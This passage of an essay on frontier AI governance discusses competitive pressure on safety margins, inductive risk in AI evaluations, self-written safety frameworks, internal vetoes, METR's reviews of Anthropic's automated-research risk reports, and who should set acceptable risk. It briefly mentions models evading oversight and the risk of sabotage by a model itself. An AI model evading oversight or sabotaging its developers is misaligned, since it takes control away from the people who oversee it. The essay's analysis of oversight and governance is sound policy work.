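The most disputed drawback of a large margin is that a careful developer may fall behind its rivals. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that this situation hadn't yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It no longer commits to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable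 regardless of what rivals do.

This could be true, but it depends on the sizes of risks that the policy doesn't estimate. Suppose a careful company's models carry a 1% risk of catastrophe and its rivals' models carry a 5% risk. If the careful company pauses, it removes its 1% risk. The pause makes the world less safe only if the rivals' risk rises by more than one percentage point, to over 6%. If the careful company's models carried a 4% risk, the rivals' risk would have to rise above 9%. So the argument gets weaker as a company's own models become more dangerous, which is when a margin matters most.

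Any company can also use this argument. Each can sincerely believe that it is more careful than its rivals, and if all of them continue for that reason, nobody keeps a margin. In a 2023 footnote about avoiding a "race to the bottom", Anthropic itself warned that the catastrophic risk of other companies' models didn't make the same risk acceptable in its own. Raman and colleagues similarly call it a slippery slope to judge each new model by the risks of those already available.

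Anthropic has partial answers. Its board and an independent trust have to explicitly approve the risk report if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. It also promises to say when it thinks its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. It will delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon match a highly capable model of its own, or if it has strong evidence that all the relevant rivals can make a strong case for safety that it can't yet match.

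Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close race with at least one careless rival, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its promises don't cover. The burden of proof has also moved. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it was unsure, but the 2026 commitments include no promise to wait if it is unsure about its rivals.

A safety margin doesn't always require a pause, even if Anthropic is right about pausing. A company can widen the margin while development continues by keeping a model for internal use, offering it only to vetted customers or testing it more often. Anterola and colleagues estimate that the same cyber abilities are far above the reference point under public access and clearly below it when only the developer's staff can use the model. Restricting customers doesn't reduce the risks of internal use, such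 as theft or sabotage by the model itself.

A shared minimum would weaken the competitive argument further, because a company that kept to it would no longer be acting alone. Measure 4.2 of the EU's Code comes close to one. Signatories may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable, whatever their rivals do. But each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and those could include a comparison with its rivals. Anterola and colleagues think outsiders could already check parts of their cyber floor, but they know of no authority that could enforce it across companies.

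## Who should choose the worst case for AI?

AI developers mostly choose their own worst cases today and disclose part of their reasoning. How much risk is acceptable should be a public decision, because a catastrophe would harm many people who have no say in what a company does. Developers and outside experts are better placed to estimate how large the risk is. In practice it's hard to separate these two jobs, and no institution yet has both the knowledge and the authority to decide well how much risk is acceptable.

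### Why evidence can't settle the choice

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one must decide whether the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Most people would want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

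Suppose evaluators put the chance that a new model would cause a catastrophe at p. Let H be the loss from releasing a dangerous model and C the loss from holding back a safe one. Releasing the model has the lower expected loss if p × H is less than (1 − p) × C, or

p < C / (C + H).

If a catastrophe would cost the public $1 trillion and an unnecessary delay would cost it $1 billion, the public's limit is about 0.1%. With p at 1%, the public would want the company to wait. But the owners of a company worth $50 billion can't lose more than $50 billion. If the delay would cost them $1 billion too, their limit is about 2%, and they would release the model. The owners and the public agree about the evidence and differ only because most of the harm would fall on people other than the owners.

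Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that such judgements also enter earlier, while researchers are still producing the evidence. In one of her examples, research on whether dioxins cause cancer in rats, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours leads to more false alarms, while not counting them means missing more real dangers. AI evaluators have borderline cases too. If 10 of a model's 100 answers would clearly help someone make a weapon and another 20 might, the score is 10% or 30%, depending on whether the evaluators count the borderline answers. If the threshold is 20%, that choice decides whether the model has crossed it.

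Richard Jeffrey took the opposing view in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He thought scientists should report how probable hypotheses are, rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decision to others. One finding can inform many decisions, and each needs its own standard of proof. People need to be surer that a vaccine contains no live virus before giving it to children than before giving it to animals. Similarly, a 1% risk from an AI model might be acceptable if only a few vetted hospitals can use it, but not if anyone can.

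Jeffrey's advice is useful because a probability gives other people more information than a verdict does. But Rudner had already pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability has decided that the evidence for that number is good enough. The way scientists classify borderline slides, as in Douglas's example, also affects the number before anyone reports it. Such choices have a limited effect on estimates for steel or snow, which draw on decades of data, but they can change estimates for AI a great deal. If evaluators leave an attacker out of the threat model, they don't estimate a probability for that attacker at all. Evaluators who follow Jeffrey therefore need to report those choices along with the number.

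### Frameworks that companies write for themselves

California's main law on advanced AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53), requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. Each developer designs its own framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law gives them this role because they hold much of the technical expertise, and then empowers government bodies to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

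A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. That is a thousandth of the $1 billion in damage that makes a single incident catastrophic under the law. The rule also gives companies a reason to make weak or vague commitments, which are harder to break.

The EU's Code of Practice requires more. Companies that sign it must justify their criteria for acceptable risk to the AI Office, but they still write those criteria themselves. They also have some room to decide what their documents cover. For example, OpenAI applies the framework it wrote for both sets of rules to models it has released, but to internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model evades oversight.

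In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. Many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

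A company without a stated risk tolerance still accepts some level of risk, which depends on the safeguards it decides are enough. But outsiders can't easily tell what that level is or notice when it rises.

The scores have limits. Stelling and her colleagues worked at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies, and one of them had helped develop the ideal framework they used. They graded written commitments rather than what companies do, and several companies have revised their policies since. But a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where the best practices combined would score 75% and the median was 20%. Appointing a risk officer or involving internal auditors doesn't require new science, so the field's immaturity is a poor excuse for those low scores.

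### Vetoes and dissent inside a company

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out more detailed internal checks. It recommends that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

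*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by Bu (卜), describes the review procedure. Someone outside the training team writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the safety case and estimating the risk separately, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to verify it. The leader responsible for the run answers for the safety case in performance reviews.

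Individual vetoes rightly put the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, because a run needs everyone's consent. If each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, and they judge independently, at least one will notice it 87.5% of the time. With a majority vote, the flaw would stop the run only 50% of the time. But all three work for the company and read the same documents, so their judgements won't be fully independent.

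A written dissent is useful only if people feel safe writing one. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety-case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's oversight bodies that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI accused the three of a breach of trust, which they dispute, and told the Associated Press that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Even if OpenAI is right about the reasons, a colleague who doesn't know what counts as a breach of trust may write a milder dissent.

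At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic also shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees and lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. These measures make it harder to hide a weak argument, although employees who own shares also gain from a model's release.

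### What an outside reviewer found

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several parts of Anthropic's risk reports. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers a February 2026 report in which Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR didn't think the report adequately supported this conclusion.

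The next report came out in August. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

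Anthropic's policy sets its threshold for automated research at double the normal rate of AI progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Rudner's argument applies here because the estimate was so close to the line that the evidence couldn't show which side the true figure was on. If missing a real crossing is five times as bad as a false alarm, a company should act as though it has crossed the threshold once the chance of a crossing exceeds 1 in 6. Writing "not yet" implies that Anthropic required much stronger evidence than that to raise the alarm, and it chose that standard for itself.

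METR came closer to Jeffrey's ideal. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, most of the team judged that models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Brinsa reports that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, but different assumptions about how task difficulty varies gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

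Readers can't check the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. Anthropic's reason is serious, since a safety review shouldn't help every rival go faster, but a company that only wanted to protect its business would give the same reason.

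Anthropic deserves credit for allowing the assessment. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose where they depended on redacted evidence. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, and had done neither. Still, reviewers have a reason to soften their criticism when they know the company can block publication.

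Anthropic also controls when it must have an external review. Its policy requires a full one only if a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for automated research, though its independent trust can request one at other times. So the disputed judgement about a factor of two also affected whether outsiders had to check it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

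### An argument about the yardstick

Companies have to agree on what to measure before anyone can set a shared limit. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and that they show their safeguards are adequate at each limit before going further. The plan in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) would start with a check of how well people can monitor a model. It leaves open where that first limit lies and what would count as passing.

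OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next,

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p).

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and a better model that always gives it 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10. Perplexity is an attractive measure because it changes smoothly as models improve, and nobody has to keep writing harder exam questions.

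Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning if it were limited. A model can learn to plan or use tools by practising tasks, without getting much better at predicting text, so a company near a perplexity limit could keep improving its models this way. OpenAI's September guidelines cover reinforcement learning runs, which suggests that OpenAI also sees risks in such training.

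Even an honest comparison of perplexity can mislead, because the score depends on how each model splits text into pieces. If two models predict the same document equally well, but one uses pieces half as long, its perplexity will be 4 when the other's is 16. Companies could fix this by measuring perplexity per letter on an agreed text, though they would have to keep that text out of training.

Kaplan's objections are strong against using perplexity as the only measure, but OpenAI proposed using it alongside other tests. Image-security researchers kept their 8/255 limit partly because it let them compare results, even though few real attackers had to respect it. Perplexity could also stay in use partly for that reason, despite its flaws. Any measure will also restrain some companies more than others, so although OpenAI and Anthropic both know things about measuring progress that outsiders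 don't, neither is a neutral judge of which measure to adopt.

### Who else could choose?

Anthropic doesn't think developers should have the last word. Its policy states that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is likely governance by third parties, who would decide which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate. Until then it suggests that standards bodies or auditors could do this through voluntary schemes. The main candidates have different weaknesses:

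| Who chooses | Knowledge | Incentives | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows its own models best | Gains from release, bears only part of the harm | Days or weeks | Mainly to its owners |
| Regulator | Depends on staff and access | No sales to lose, but faces lobbying | Months or years | To politicians and courts |
| Standards committee | Pools many experts | Industry members may dominate | Often years | Weak until a government adopts the standard |
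| Outside auditor | Good with full access | May want to be invited back | Weeks or months | To the client, unless the law changes that |
| Insurer | Good on common losses, poor on catastrophes | Pays claims, but only up to a limit | Months | To its owners and customers |
| Public deliberation | Needs experts to explain the options | Members share both the harm and the benefits | Months | Open to scrutiny, but members don't answer for the result |

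A regulator could set a common scale. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have government agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires, much as they already do for nuclear sites and dangerous germs. The agencies would publish the levels within six months, and independent examiners would work inside the companies. This would let people who answer to voters choose the acceptable risk, but it wouldn't guarantee a cautious choice. Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's regulator let the plant's owner wait for more expert advice about tsunamis without requiring any protection in the meantime.

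Committees of experts and industry representatives have set margins in structural codes that people have accepted for decades, but they had a long record of buildings to work from. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most AI risk standards predate today's general-purpose systems, and that fast change has left little stable scientific consensus. A committee setting margins for AI would therefore have little consensus to write into a standard, and the models may have changed by the time one forms.

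Auditors can respond faster, but only if companies give them access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that this pilot appeared much more restrictive.

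Even outside review can take a long time. METR published its view of the mid-July models 113 days later. At the doubled pace of progress Anthropic uses as an illustration, effective compute grows almost fourfold in that time. Anthropic's old policy required it to test again after that much growth.

Independence is also hard to secure, because few people understand these systems and many of them move between the companies and their overseers. Singer and colleagues disclose that, since contributing to *Trust but Verify*, one person has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third California's emergency services office. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include "cool off periods", which should help but also shrink an already small pool.

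Insurers have a direct interest in getting the odds right, and they could usefully price frequent harms such as fraud or data leaks. But their premiums would leave out most of the harm from a catastrophe whose losses far exceed the policy limit. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 billion, and a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. The public faces an expected loss of $1 billion a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million, so the premium would reflect about a thousandth of the expected harm.

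Public deliberation, for example by a randomly chosen panel of citizens, suits questions on which experts have no special authority. A panel can say how much delay to a new medicine people would accept to avoid a given chance of disaster, and whether it matters to them who would be harmed. A regulator could then turn the answers into a numerical target, like the reliability targets that national authorities in Europe choose for buildings. The panel can't judge technical questions, such as whether testers brought out a model's full abilities.

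### Would reviewers only be guessing?

Westover doubts that giving the decision to outsiders would help much at present. Under one popular proposal, a company would have to convince third-party auditors that a model is safe, and halt development if it could not. He argues that because nobody knows how to make a compelling safety case for a dangerous model, the auditors' judgements would be unprincipled and open to favouritism, and pressure to keep going would probably make their approval a formality.

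He also compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes work less well than expected. As a stopgap, he would prefer blunt rules, such as a ban on using any model for AI research during its first six months, or a cap on the computing power companies use for that research.

The best reply starts from his own premise that nobody can make a compelling case for a dangerous model. If that is true, an auditor who applies the rule honestly has to reject every such case, and the result would be a halt. Auditors would approve a case only if they gave in to pressure, so the main problem is their independence rather than the state of the science. If nobody reviews the case, the developer's executives make the same judgement, and they have more to gain from saying yes.

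There is some evidence that reviewers can resist pressure. METR publicly disagreed with parts of two Anthropic reports, although it depended on the company for access. But neither disagreement could stop a training run. A reviewer whose refusal would cost a company billions of dollars would face far more pressure, and nobody has yet tried giving a reviewer that power over advanced AI. Westover's prediction could well be right for auditors whom the companies choose and pay, but it is less convincing for examiners whom a regulator appoints and the companies can't dismiss.

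His blunt rules require judgement too, since someone has to pick six months rather than three or twelve. But anyone with access to the records can check whether a company has complied, and no clever argument can change the answer. The rules also slow down every company, including one whose safety case has an error nobody has noticed. However, a fixed delay treats harmless and dangerous models alike, so it can't replace a judgement about the particular model. A government could use both, with a simple limit that applies to everyone and a review that can add to that limit but not relax it.

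Someone also has to decide what happens while the experts disagree. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, before anyone has established whether the alert was real. A regulator could apply the same default to disputed thresholds. If a company's estimate and its reviewer's are on different sides of a threshold, the company would have to use the safeguards for the higher level until they resolve the disagreement.
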